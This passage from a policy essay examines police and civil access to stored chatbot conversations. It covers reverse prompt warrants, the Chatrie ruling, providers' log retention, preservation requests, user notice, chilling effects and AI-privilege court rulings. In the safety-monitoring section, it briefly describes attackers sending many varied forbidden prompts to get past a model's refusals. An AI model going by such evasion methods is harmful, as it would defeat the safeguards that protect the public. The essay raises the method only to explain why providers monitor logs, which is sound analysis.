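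Many people on such a list would be innocent. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If one in a million had asked something like the detective's question, the search would return about a thousand accounts, perhaps one of them the arsonist's. The rest would belong to novelists, firefighters, insurance staff and people who had seen a fire on the news. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who had searched for a street address, which could identify party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier as well as a suspected arsonist. A chat log would expose such people more than a search query would, because they may have told the chatbot why they were asking. That explanation might clear them, but the police would have to read it first.

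### Ohm's argument and *Chatrie*

Ohm opposes reverse searches in general. According to Pfefferkorn's summary of his Lawfare paper, Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorize them and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. So far, police have mainly used reverse search warrants that cover everyone near a place or everyone who searched for certain words, and Ohm expects chatbots to be next.

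Reverse warrants fit badly with the constitutional requirements of probable cause and a specific description. Police normally ask for the records of someone they already suspect, but a reverse warrant uses everyone's records to find a suspect, so police have no particular reason to suspect most of the people whose data they search. Defenders of such warrants can reply that a company's software, not an officer, goes through the data, and that police see only the matches. That reply seems strong in the Maine case, because the text pointed to one person. It is much weaker for the warehouse question, where police would see a thousand people's chats and have little reason to suspect any one of them.

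The U.S. Supreme Court took up part of this question in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and witnesses saw him apparently talking on a phone. Police got a geofence warrant, which required Google to find the phones that had been near the building. Police could adapt Google's three-step procedure to chatbots.

| Step | Geofence warrant in *Chatrie* | A similar warrant for prompts |
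|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google gave police anonymized data on 19 phones that had been within 150 meters of the building in the hour around the robbery | The provider searches all its logs and gives police the matching conversations without names |
| 2 | Police chose nine phones, and Google gave them two hours of movements, including outside the area | Police choose some accounts, and the provider hands over more of their conversations |
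| 3 | Google named the owners of three phones, one of whom was Okello Chatrie | The provider gives names, addresses and payment details |

Six justices agreed that the police carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. In the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data were too little to count and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. She reasoned that people don't surrender their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. She compared location records to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

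This makes it much more likely that police need a warrant to read chat logs, whether or not the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. A conversation with ChatGPT is closer to a private document than a list of map coordinates is. Kagan's reasoning is also in tension with Stein's view, five months earlier, that users had shared their chats voluntarily. It doesn't overturn his ruling, because he was weighing privacy in a lawsuit between private parties rather than deciding whether the government had carried out a search.

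The Court left the lower court to decide whether each of the geofence warrant's three steps met the Fourth Amendment's requirements. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the later steps weren't specific enough, and Justice Neil Gorsuch would have treated the data as Chatrie's property, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). If other judges adopted Gorsuch's approach, it would be harder to defend giving a copy of the warrant only to the company that stores the data.

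*Chatrie* does not settle whether reverse prompt warrants are lawful. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn predicted that the losing side would look for ways to distinguish later cases from it. One open question is whether searching every user's chats counts as a search of every user or only of those whose chats the police receive.

In the meantime, companies' own choices affect which demands they can answer or refuse. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing location history on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The Maine warrant arguably met that test by quoting text that only one account could have produced. The warehouse question would not meet it, so OpenAI could cite its published policy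 as a reason to refuse.

### Notice of a reverse warrant

A public announcement before the search would also warn the arsonist. An announcement afterwards would do little harm, and the public now hears about such warrants only by chance. It learned of the Maine warrant because a court unsealed the papers and a journalist read them. California's published reports of warrants with no identified target come closest to such an announcement. EFF asks AI companies to count bulk demands separately in their transparency reports, and that count would be more useful if they also reported how many accounts each search returned.

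If a provider notified everyone whose chats it searched, it would be telling nearly all its users that the police had looked for something and that their chats hadn't matched. Most people could do nothing with that information, and after about ten such messages they would stop reading them. That information belongs in a transparency report.

A representative would be most useful before the judge signs the warrant, since the judge otherwise hears only from the police. A lawyer bound to secrecy could ask how many people the search was likely to identify and whether the detective could search for more distinctive text. This protects people whom notice would reach too late. The obstacles are delay and the number of lawyers needed if these warrants become as common as geofence warrants did. Courts could reserve the procedure for warrants likely to match more than a few accounts.

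Notice to identified users matters most, but "identified" should not mean only people whose names the police learn. In *Chatrie*, the police learned three names but received the movements of 19 phones. Data on the nine phones they followed further showed visits to homes, a school and a hospital, so the records weren't anonymous in practice even without names. A rule that covered only the three named people would leave out the other 16. The gap could be larger with chat logs, because the police might read a thousand people's conversations and identify only a handful of them. The better rule is to notify everyone whose conversations reached the police, named or not, once secrecy is no longer necessary.

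Only the provider can notify users the demand doesn't name. The police don't know who those people are, and learning their names in order to write to them would make the intrusion worse. The provider can look up the accounts without telling the police anything new. The federal statute doesn't require it to notify these users, and a gag order could delay or prevent the message. Under OpenAI's current promise, someone in Nora's position would have a reasonable claim to an email, since the company would have disclosed information about her. But it's unclear from the promise whether a conversation without a name attached counts as information about her.

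## How does the time that logs are kept affect notice?

A provider can only hand over logs it still holds, so its retention period limits how far back a legal demand can reach. The main objection to notice, that a warned suspect will destroy the evidence, is much weaker if the provider can save a copy of the log before telling the user.

### How long the main chatbots keep conversations

The table lists the log retention periods in four providers' policies: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for Claude's personal plans, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and a page about Grok from xAI (2025).

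| Kind of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read it | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | Not stated | 72 hours | Up to 30 days |
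| Used to improve the model | Not stated | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read it | Not stated |
| Flagged for safety | Longer if security requires | Up to 2 years | Longer if security requires | Longer if safety or security requires |

Microsoft keeps conversations with its Copilot chatbot for 18 months by default, and users can delete them sooner.

These retention periods limit how much a legal demand can reach, though a warrant usually asks for less. The defaults make a large difference. Someone who joined ChatGPT in 2023 and never deleted anything has about three years of conversations on OpenAI's servers, while a Gemini user who never changed the settings has 18 months of conversations on Google's.

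Deleting a chat also removes less than most people would expect. A file saved to ChatGPT's file library, such as an insurance policy, stays there after the user deletes the chat. Google keeps some data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until they delete their whole account. If a user rates one of Claude's replies with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic can keep the data associated with that feedback for five years.

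Flagged chats matter most because they are the most likely to interest the police. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for two years, and may keep the score its safety software assigned to that chat for seven years. Anthropic doesn't promise on its retention page to tell users when a chat is flagged, so they may believe that a flagged chat they deleted was gone within 30 days.

If a provider has really cut the link between a de-identified copy of a log and the user's account, a warrant naming that account shouldn't reach the copy. A reverse prompt warrant that quoted the text still might, and the provider then wouldn't know whom to notify.

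Business customers can get much shorter periods. Anthropic deletes within 30 days what developers send through its API, the interface that lets other software use Claude, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. It keeps nothing for some customers under "zero data retention" agreements. OpenAI offers eligible API customers similar terms. Neither company offers an equivalent for personal accounts. Even a temporary ChatGPT chat can stay on the servers for 30 days.

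### Preservation requests

Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, a preservation request bars a provider from deleting the requested records for 90 days, or 180 if the agency renews the request. It covers only what the provider has when the request arrives, so it doesn't help the agency get chats the provider has already erased.

According to *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (Kerr, 2021), internet providers copy hundreds of thousands of accounts a year in response to these requests from American investigators, who usually have no specific suspicion about the account owner. Owners almost never find out. The Act lets the provider decide whether to notify them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to do so.

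Many of these copies may never lead to a demand for content. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received preservation requests covering 29 accounts and content requests covering 8, so at least 21 of the preserved accounts had no content request in that period, though warrants may have followed later.

The time limit is also less strict than it looks. The ACLU's *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* argues that investigators often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant. A brief published by the ACLU of Alaska says that Yahoo kept a copy of one man's account for nine months without a warrant, although the Act provides for six at most. Kerr writes on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that if the investigator never comes back, the provider will usually notice eventually and delete the copy. The section sets no deadline for deletion.

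Kerr argues that the copying is itself a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, because the provider acts for the government and takes away the owner's control of the account. He would ordinarily require probable cause, but would let investigators freeze an account while they draft a warrant application. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in a case about a Yahoo user named Rosenow. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court found that preservation did not meaningfully interfere with his possession of his data or let the government see any of it without further legal process.

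The court's reasoning is persuasive for a chat that the user has kept, because she can still open it and the police can't. It is weaker for a chat she has deleted, because the request has, without her knowledge, taken away her ability to erase it.

### Copying first and telling the user afterwards

In 1986, Congress provided a way to notify customers while preserving evidence. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2704, an agency that demands content with a subpoena or a 2703(d) order can require the provider to make a backup copy without telling the customer. The agency must have reason to believe that notice may lead to the destruction of evidence. The provider has two business days to make the copy. Once the provider confirms that it has done so, the agency has three days to notify the customer. The customer then has 14 days to challenge the demand in court, and the provider must hold the copy for at least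 that long.

Investigators now use warrants to get content, so they rarely use this procedure. A provider can still follow the same sequence of steps voluntarily. Suppose Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, deleted a chat on February 20, before the Ohio detective sent his preservation request. Suppose also that he did not ask for a gag order, and that OpenAI gave her seven days' warning, as Automattic usually does.

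| Day | Date | What happens | Can Nora still destroy the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 20 | Nora deletes the chat, and OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days | Yes, by waiting |
| 11 | March 3 | The preservation request arrives, and OpenAI copies what it holds, including the deleted chat | No |
| 25 | March 17 | A judge signs the warrant, and OpenAI checks it and emails Nora | No |
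| 30 | March 22 | OpenAI would have erased the chat by now without the request | No |
| 32 | March 24 | OpenAI gives the detective the January and February chats | No |
| 101 | June 1 | The 90 days end unless the detective has renewed the request | No, because the police have it |

When the email arrives on day 25, Nora can delete every other chat and close her account without changing what the detective receives. The concern that notice leads to destroyed evidence therefore doesn't apply to the log itself in this case.

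Timing matters more before the copy exists. If Nora had deleted the chat on January 25, OpenAI would have erased it by February 24 and the detective would have found nothing on March 3. Nobody had told Nora anything, so he would have lost the chat because of the retention period rather than because of notice. Shorter retention periods leave even less time. A detective who hears on a Friday evening about a temporary Gemini chat has until about Monday evening to get a request to Google.

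OpenAI could make the copy on the day it receives the warrant, without a preservation request, and email Nora afterwards. So a company can give prior notice without relying on the suspicionless copying that Kerr objects to, as long as the warrant arrives before the deletion date.

### Where copying is not enough

A copy on OpenAI's servers protects only the evidence that OpenAI holds. Nora may also have saved an answer to her laptop, photographed the screen with her phone or written notes on paper. An email about the warrant would give her a reason to get rid of them. The detective could search her home on the day OpenAI writes to her, but only if he has probable cause for that search too and knows where to look.

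Logs held by other providers leave a similar gap. If Nora also used Grok, a warning from OpenAI might prompt her to delete her Grok conversations, and xAI would erase them within 30 days. The detective can send preservation requests only to companies he knows she uses.

Copying also does nothing about the other harms that can justify a gag order, such as flight or the intimidation of a witness.

These gaps limit the objection to particular cases. Once OpenAI has confirmed that it has a copy of Nora's chats, a detective has a poor argument that she will delete them, but a better one that she will burn the receipts in her garage. Before signing a gag order based on the destruction of evidence, judges could sensibly ask whether the provider has already preserved the account, though the Act doesn't tell them to.

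### When the provider has nothing to hand over

Google has shown that a company can put data beyond the reach of legal demands by changing where it stores them. Its Location History feature, which about 592 million people had turned on by 2018, recorded where users' phones had been. By 2021, geofence warrants made up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

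In December 2023 Google announced that it would move these records to users' own devices and cut the default storage time from 18 months to three. It finished the move in July 2025, according to Resch in Criminal Legal News. Users can still back up their records with Google, but the backup is encrypted so that Google can't read it. Reason's *Controversial Geofence Warrants Face Supreme Court Challenge* (2026) quotes a March 2026 filing in which Google told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants. Google had also objected to more than 3,000 such warrants on constitutional grounds, but it had nothing to produce because it had moved the data.

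This also affects notice, because police who want a particular person's location history now generally need that person's phone, and people tend to notice when police take their phone. The protection covers only one company's records, though, and police can still ask other companies that store location data.

A chatbot is harder to redesign than a location log because a phone can store a list of places by itself. The large models behind ChatGPT and Claude run on the provider's servers, which have to process the prompt to answer it. The provider can still discard the conversation afterwards, let someone else store it, or process it where its own staff can't see it.

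Meta took the last approach on May 13, 2026, when it launched a WhatsApp mode for talking to its AI assistant. Conversations go to hardware that Meta built so that the company can't see inside. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, calls it the first mass-market service to enforce confidentiality by design instead of by promise. Christakis had proposed a similar design, so he is not a neutral judge, but it is plausible that, as he says, Meta can't easily hand over a conversation it can't read.

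OpenAI and Anthropic have built comparable systems for businesses only. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which the customer stores its own conversations or holds the only keys to an encrypted copy at OpenAI. Software checks the conversations for misuse and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI does keep images that may show child sexual abuse, so that staff can review them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys.

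Police who want a conversation from one of these customers will generally have to ask the business for it, so once again the employee who typed the prompts depends on the employer for notice.

There is little outside evidence that these systems work as described. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite customer feedback in their announcements, but neither cites an independent security test. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September 2026. WhatsApp users can't inspect Meta's hardware, and a flaw in it or a later software change could expose their conversations without their noticing. Google's claim about location data is easier to believe because Google made it to the Supreme Court in a case where the government was on the other side and had a strong reason to correct it if it was wrong.

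Even with a perfect system of this kind, the provider still has an account name, an email address and payment details, the kind of data that Homeland Security's subpoenas have mostly sought. So a service that can't read its users' chats should still promise to notify them when their data is legally demanded.

### The cost to safety monitoring

Stored logs also help providers catch people who misuse their systems, including some whose misuse isn't visible in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each looks like an isolated attempt unless the company can compare them. Espionage and extortion campaigns can similarly be spread over many accounts.

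For this reason Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, and began keeping business customers' prompts and replies for 30 days. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. That August, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's. Anthropic announced its customer-controlled system about two weeks later.

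The headline on Willing's article overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for the models the company released in November 2026. Eligible businesses can have zero retention only until the new system is ready.

The compromise works for businesses because they have their own security staff. When the software finds something suspicious in a bank's traffic, it alerts the bank, whose employees can investigate. A personal account has no such staff, so if the software alerted only the user, a man planning to attack a school would be the only person to learn that it had detected his plan.

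If OpenAI couldn't read its users' chats, most of its referrals to the police would therefore end. That would spare people it reports by mistake, but it would also stop any reports that prevent an attack.

A less drastic option is for the company to scan chats as they arrive, keep the flagged ones and quickly erase the rest. It would probably erase Nora's questions about her insurance within days, but her question about how fast a warehouse burns might be among the few it kept.

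## Does the prospect of disclosure change what people tell a chatbot?

Retention periods limit what a legal demand can reach, but users decide what goes into the log. If they hold back because the police might read their conversations, chatbots become less useful for questions that people find hard to ask anyone else, such as how to leave a violent partner.

Knowing that the police can demand chat logs probably makes people more careful about what they tell a chatbot, mainly on subjects that could look incriminating. A company's promise to notify users could reduce that caution, but only among those who have read the promise and believe it. It could also make users more cautious by reminding them that legal demands happen. Receiving a notice would probably have a much larger effect on the recipient. Few people ever get one, and notices would affect other users only if recipients talked about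 them or journalists reported them.

Nearly all the research is about people who know that someone may be watching. Much less is about promises to notify users of legal demands, and almost none is about the notices themselves.

### After the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about PRISM, a program through which the National Security Agency obtained data from American internet companies. Many people learned at about the same time that the government could see what they did online, so researchers could compare their behavior before and after.

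In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney studied traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects that might worry readers. The Washington Times (2016) reports that all 48 articles, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", related to terrorism. Traffic fell by nearly 30 percent after the revelations, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow. It fell more for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive.

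*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google Trends, which shows how popular a term is over time. Independent raters had scored each term for sensitivity. Priceonomics reports that people inside and outside the United States searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government, such as "nerve agent" and "dirty bomb". People in other countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", but Americans did not.

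Other things also changed in 2013, which weakens both studies. The Boston Marathon bombing in April probably sent readers to articles about terrorism, and their interest may already have been fading by June. That would not explain why people abroad searched less for "gender reassignment", so the Google study is somewhat harder to dismiss. But Google Trends shows a term's share of searches rather than the number, so a term can decline because people search more for other things. Neither study followed individuals, and some of the missing readers may have moved to a more private service instead of giving up.

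Tucker herself saw reasons to expect no effect. She wrote in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that the revelations might have been of limited interest to many people. Surveys suggest that most Americans carried on as before. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25 percent of those who had heard of the surveillance programs had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat", and 17 percent had changed their use of search engines that much.

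Chatbot users might react less than Wikipedia readers did. Someone idly curious about car bombs can easily skip the article, whereas someone with a frightening symptom needs an answer. But a chat log reveals far more than a page view, so a person who does worry has more reason to hold back.

### What people tell chatbots, and what they believe

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47 percent had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35 percent about their finances and 13 percent about legal matters. They did so even though, on average, they slightly doubted that their chats would stay private, rating their agreement at 40 on a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is strong agreement.

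Each participant also rated 30 short scenarios in which an organization received ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the reason for sharing, and whether the user knew. On a 100-point scale, participants rated sharing without informing the user 4.15 points less appropriate than sharing after asking for consent. When the user was informed but not asked for consent, the difference was only 0.37 points, which could easily be chance. Ratings did not detectably differ between hospitals and government agencies.

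This is the closest thing to evidence that people care about notice itself, and encouragingly, informing them did nearly as well as asking them. But the effect is small, and the scenarios concerned data collection rather than police demands. The ratings also don't measure behavior, and people who say they would mind might type the same things anyway.

In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often thought chatbots riskier for their privacy than search engines or period-tracking apps. They still shared sensitive details, partly because they wanted personalized answers. Chatbot design may also encourage disclosure. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which human-like cues and empathetic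 replies led even privacy-conscious people to disclose more.

Some of this openness comes from a mistaken belief about privacy. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), researchers interviewed 21 people about using chatbots for mental health. Seven believed that their conversations were protected by health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the American law that binds doctors and hospitals. Seventeen had only a vague idea of what happened to their data.

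Two commercial surveys asked directly about legal demands. Kolmogorov Law, a California law firm, polled 1,000 chatbot users in October 2025, and half didn't know that lawyers could subpoena their conversations as evidence, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (2025). KEYT reports that 65 percent of those polled would be concerned if their chats were used in a court case. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that only 25 percent of respondents knew that the government could subpoena chats. This lower level of awareness may be due to the sample, which included people who don't use AI. Both sponsors benefit from worried users, since one sells legal services and the other offers a private chatbot, but the widespread ignorance they found is consistent with the interviews.

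If half or more of users don't know that their logs can be legally demanded, the prospect can't yet affect what they tell a chatbot, and they might become less candid as they find out. There is little sign of that so far. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up substantially since the summer of 2024, a period that includes the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations. But Pew changed the wording of its question in between, and the number of users doesn't show what they leave out of their messages.

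Knowing more also doesn't reliably make people more careful. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Their knowledge of companies' data practices varied widely, and those who knew a lot were not consistently more concerned or cautious. Some took precautions, such as using temporary chats or a service that needs no account. Others had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time.

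That last finding matters for notice because it shows that a published promise can influence people's choices. But that promise was about not linking data across conversations, and nobody in the study seems to have chosen a chatbot for its policy on legal demands. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a Chinese survey of 846 adults on how six conditions, including notification, changed their willingness to let others see mental health information. The summary lists consent and confidentiality as strong influences, but not notification.

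### How to test notice directly

No published study seems to have tested whether notice of legal demands changes what people tell a chatbot. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to read one of four messages, then asking them to discuss a real personal problem with the chatbot they already use.

| Group | Message before the conversation |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about legal demands |
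| Warning | Police and lawyers can demand your chats |
| Warning and promise | The same, plus a promise that the company will email you before handing anything over unless a court forbids it |
| Warning and silence | The same, plus a statement that the company doesn't tell users about demands |

Comparing the control group with the warning group would show how knowing that logs can be legally demanded affects what people tell a chatbot. The promise group would show whether notice restores any candor lost to the warning, and the silence group would show whether secrecy reduces candor further. Software on each volunteer's computer could count the personal details in each conversation and send the researcher only the totals, so the study wouldn't create more logs that could be subpoenaed.

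The 4.15-point effect that Tran and colleagues found is about 0.13 of a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, the study would need about 900 people in each of its four groups, or 3,600 in all.

Part of a method for testing this already exists. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), students used an imitation of ChatGPT, first without a privacy panel and then with one that displayed a warning and made them confirm before sending. Because everyone saw the panel second, practice alone could have changed what they did, so it would be better to randomly assign people to use the chatbot with or without the panel. The students also worked on set tasks with invented secrets, which people presumably share more freely than their own.

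Because gag orders expire at different times, a provider could study how real notices affect people's chatbot use. It could count how many messages people send before and after they learn of a demand, and compare them with people whose data the police have also obtained but whom the provider can't yet notify because of a gag order. Sending people false notices of a police demand instead would be cruel. The two groups would differ in other ways, and at the rate OpenAI currently receives demands, it might take years to collect enough cases.

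### The case for an "AI privilege"

American courts protect some conversations to encourage candor. Attorney-client privilege, for example, lets people refuse to disclose what they told their lawyer, even if it would help the other side. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognized a similar privilege for psychotherapy because patients who fear disclosure may not speak frankly.

In June 2025, during the dispute over deleted chats, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege," writing on X that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The following month he said on a podcast that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that OpenAI could have to produce those conversations in a lawsuit. In Kolmogorov Law's survey, 67 percent of respondents wanted chats to have the same legal protection as conversations with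 a lawyer or doctor, according to so.gay's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*.

The law professor Ira Robbins objects that every recognized privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and faces discipline for breaking them. Chatbots aren't licensed, so they can't be disciplined in this way. This describes existing privileges well, but it doesn't settle whether there should be a new one for chatbot conversations, because someone who can't afford a therapist may need the protection as much as someone who can.

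Deciding what a privilege should cover seems harder. Lawyers' clients are protected only when they seek legal advice, but people ask chatbots about all sorts of things. A privilege for all conversations would cover the question Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, asked about how fast a warehouse burns. A privilege for only legal, medical and mental health questions would be easier to defend, but a judge might have to read the chats to decide which ones qualified.

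Altman also has an interest in a broad privilege, because plaintiffs use ChatGPT logs as evidence against OpenAI and the privilege could keep some of those logs out of court. Legislators could reduce that problem by giving the privilege to the user alone, so that OpenAI couldn't invoke it for its own benefit.

People already confide in chatbots without a legal privilege, which suggests that they don't need one to speak openly. But many of them wrongly believe that they have this protection, and they may be less open once they learn that they don't.

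A privilege would also depend on notice, because users have to know about a demand to claim the privilege. A gag order could keep them from finding out until the police had read the chats.

### Heppner and the rulings that followed

In 2026 courts began deciding whether existing rules protect chats with an AI. The two rules that matter most are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome work product protection by showing a strong need.

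Bradley Heppner, the executive whose fraud case was discussed earlier, used Claude after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target. He wrote reports on his possible defenses without his lawyers' direction. FBI agents found about 31 documents of these exchanges when they searched his home. Anthropic didn't supply them, so the case didn't involve notice from the provider.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither rule protected the documents. He rejected attorney-client privilege for three reasons. Claude is not an attorney, which he said "alone disposes" of the claim. The exchanges were not confidential. And Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice. Heppner's lawyers said he had used it in order to talk to them, but Rakoff held that the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff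 thought this third reason was a closer call, and he left open whether the result would differ if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy only for his finding on confidentiality. The policy told users that the company collected their prompts and Claude's replies, trained its models on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities, even without a subpoena. Heppner would have lost on attorney-client privilege even without that finding, because Claude is not a lawyer. The policy did not affect the ruling on work product, which went against him because his lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents.

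Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the decision left open whether another provider's policy would change the analysis. The decision makes it awkward for companies to warn users about disclosure, because a warning also lets prosecutors argue that the users had no expectation of confidentiality. Promising to notify users might not help much, since it also implies that the company may have to hand over their chats.

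Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, called the ruling flawed and a threat to the access to legal help that AI tools can offer. They asked whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result by arguing that a chatbot acts as a party to the conversation. That distinction is somewhat persuasive, because a translator passes on the client's words, while Claude's answers to Heppner contained new ideas. But it doesn't support the ruling's reasoning about the privacy policy, which would apply equally to an AI translator whose provider kept the text.

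Most of the other courts have ruled more favorably for users, mainly in civil cases. Crowell (2026), a law firm that tracks the rulings, lists four of the six decisions below. The other two come from a Texas court and a New York state court.

| Case and date | Who used the AI? | What did the court decide? | Did the provider's access to the chats remove protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February 10 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product | No |
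| *United States v. Heppner*, February 17 | A criminal defendant with lawyers | No protection | Yes for privilege, while work product failed for other reasons |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March 30 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Can be work product, but he had to name the AI tool | No |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, June 3 | A company representative who was not a lawyer | Most of the chats were work product | No |
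| *Assini v. Hayward*, June 4 | A defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed | No |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, October 21 | A defendant | No blanket protection, but possible for specific documents | Not by itself |

The judge in *Warner* called chatbots "tools, not persons" and held that a litigant gives up work product protection only by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it. According to Kilpatrick's *Recent Decisions Spark Questions on Generative AI, Privilege, and Privacy Expectations*, the judge warned that the opposite rule would wipe out the protection wherever people draft with modern software. In Texas, Judge Grant Dorfman read the disputed chats in private before ruling, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* says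 the court disagreed with *Heppner*. The court in *Tym v. Cerno* followed *Morgan* but limited its ruling to that case.

*Assini v. Hayward* (2026) comes closest to addressing notice. The plaintiffs in a business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts that John Recchio, who was representing himself, had used to prepare his court papers. Recchio asked the court to quash the subpoena. Judge Rhonda Fischer granted his request, adopting the view in *Morgan* that a person can reasonably "expect some privacy and confidentiality" from an AI tool even though a company stores the data. She didn't discuss the Stored Communications Act, which would have required OpenAI to refuse the subpoena if the Act covers ChatGPT. Recchio succeeded because he knew about the demand in time and could explain to the judge why he had written the prompts.

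Heppner's lawyers had a similar chance to object, though he lost. They knew what the FBI had taken, and the government agreed to set the documents aside until the judge ruled. If prosecutors had obtained the same exchanges from Anthropic under a gag order, his lawyers couldn't have asked for that.

These rulings protect only a small part of what people tell chatbots. Work-product protection covers preparation for a lawsuit, so it wouldn't cover most questions about an illness or a marriage. It would protect Nora's chats about her insurance only if she had written them with a legal case in mind.

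### Would frequent notices frighten users more than secrecy does?

Notices could frighten the people who get them. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research in which personal legal threats, and certainty of government surveillance, led to more self-censorship than existing laws did. After a national security law took effect in Hong Kong, Twitter users there deleted old posts, closed or restricted their accounts and avoided political subjects. An email saying that the police want your conversations is much more personal than a law, so a woman who receives one after asking about abortion pills may stop asking a chatbot about her health, and may not ask a doctor instead.

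But very few people would receive notices at the present rate of demands, and the fear a notice causes comes mostly from the demand itself. The recipient has a real reason to be careful. If the company doesn't tell her about the demand, she stays candid only because she doesn't know that the police may ask for what she writes next.

Secrecy affects a much larger group, because people who know that a company may stay silent can't tell whether it has already handed over their chats. The Snowden studies fit this account, since the surveillance was secret and the drop in searches came mostly from people who didn't know whether they had been watched. But the studies can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of surveillance, and people might have reacted the same way to a program that notified everyone it watched.

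Keeping legal demands secret probably discourages candor more than notifying users does, but this judgment rests on indirect evidence. Secrecy also has this effect only on users who know that the police can demand their chats, and more people learn this with each news story about a warrant or court order.

Notice could damage candor most after a reverse prompt warrant. The detective's warehouse search, for example, could lead the company to email about a thousand people, nearly all of them innocent, and some would tell their friends. The company would probably frighten people less if it explained why the search had matched them, which messages the police had received and whether the search was over, instead of saying only that it had given their data to the authorities.

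## When is a company justified in not telling the user?

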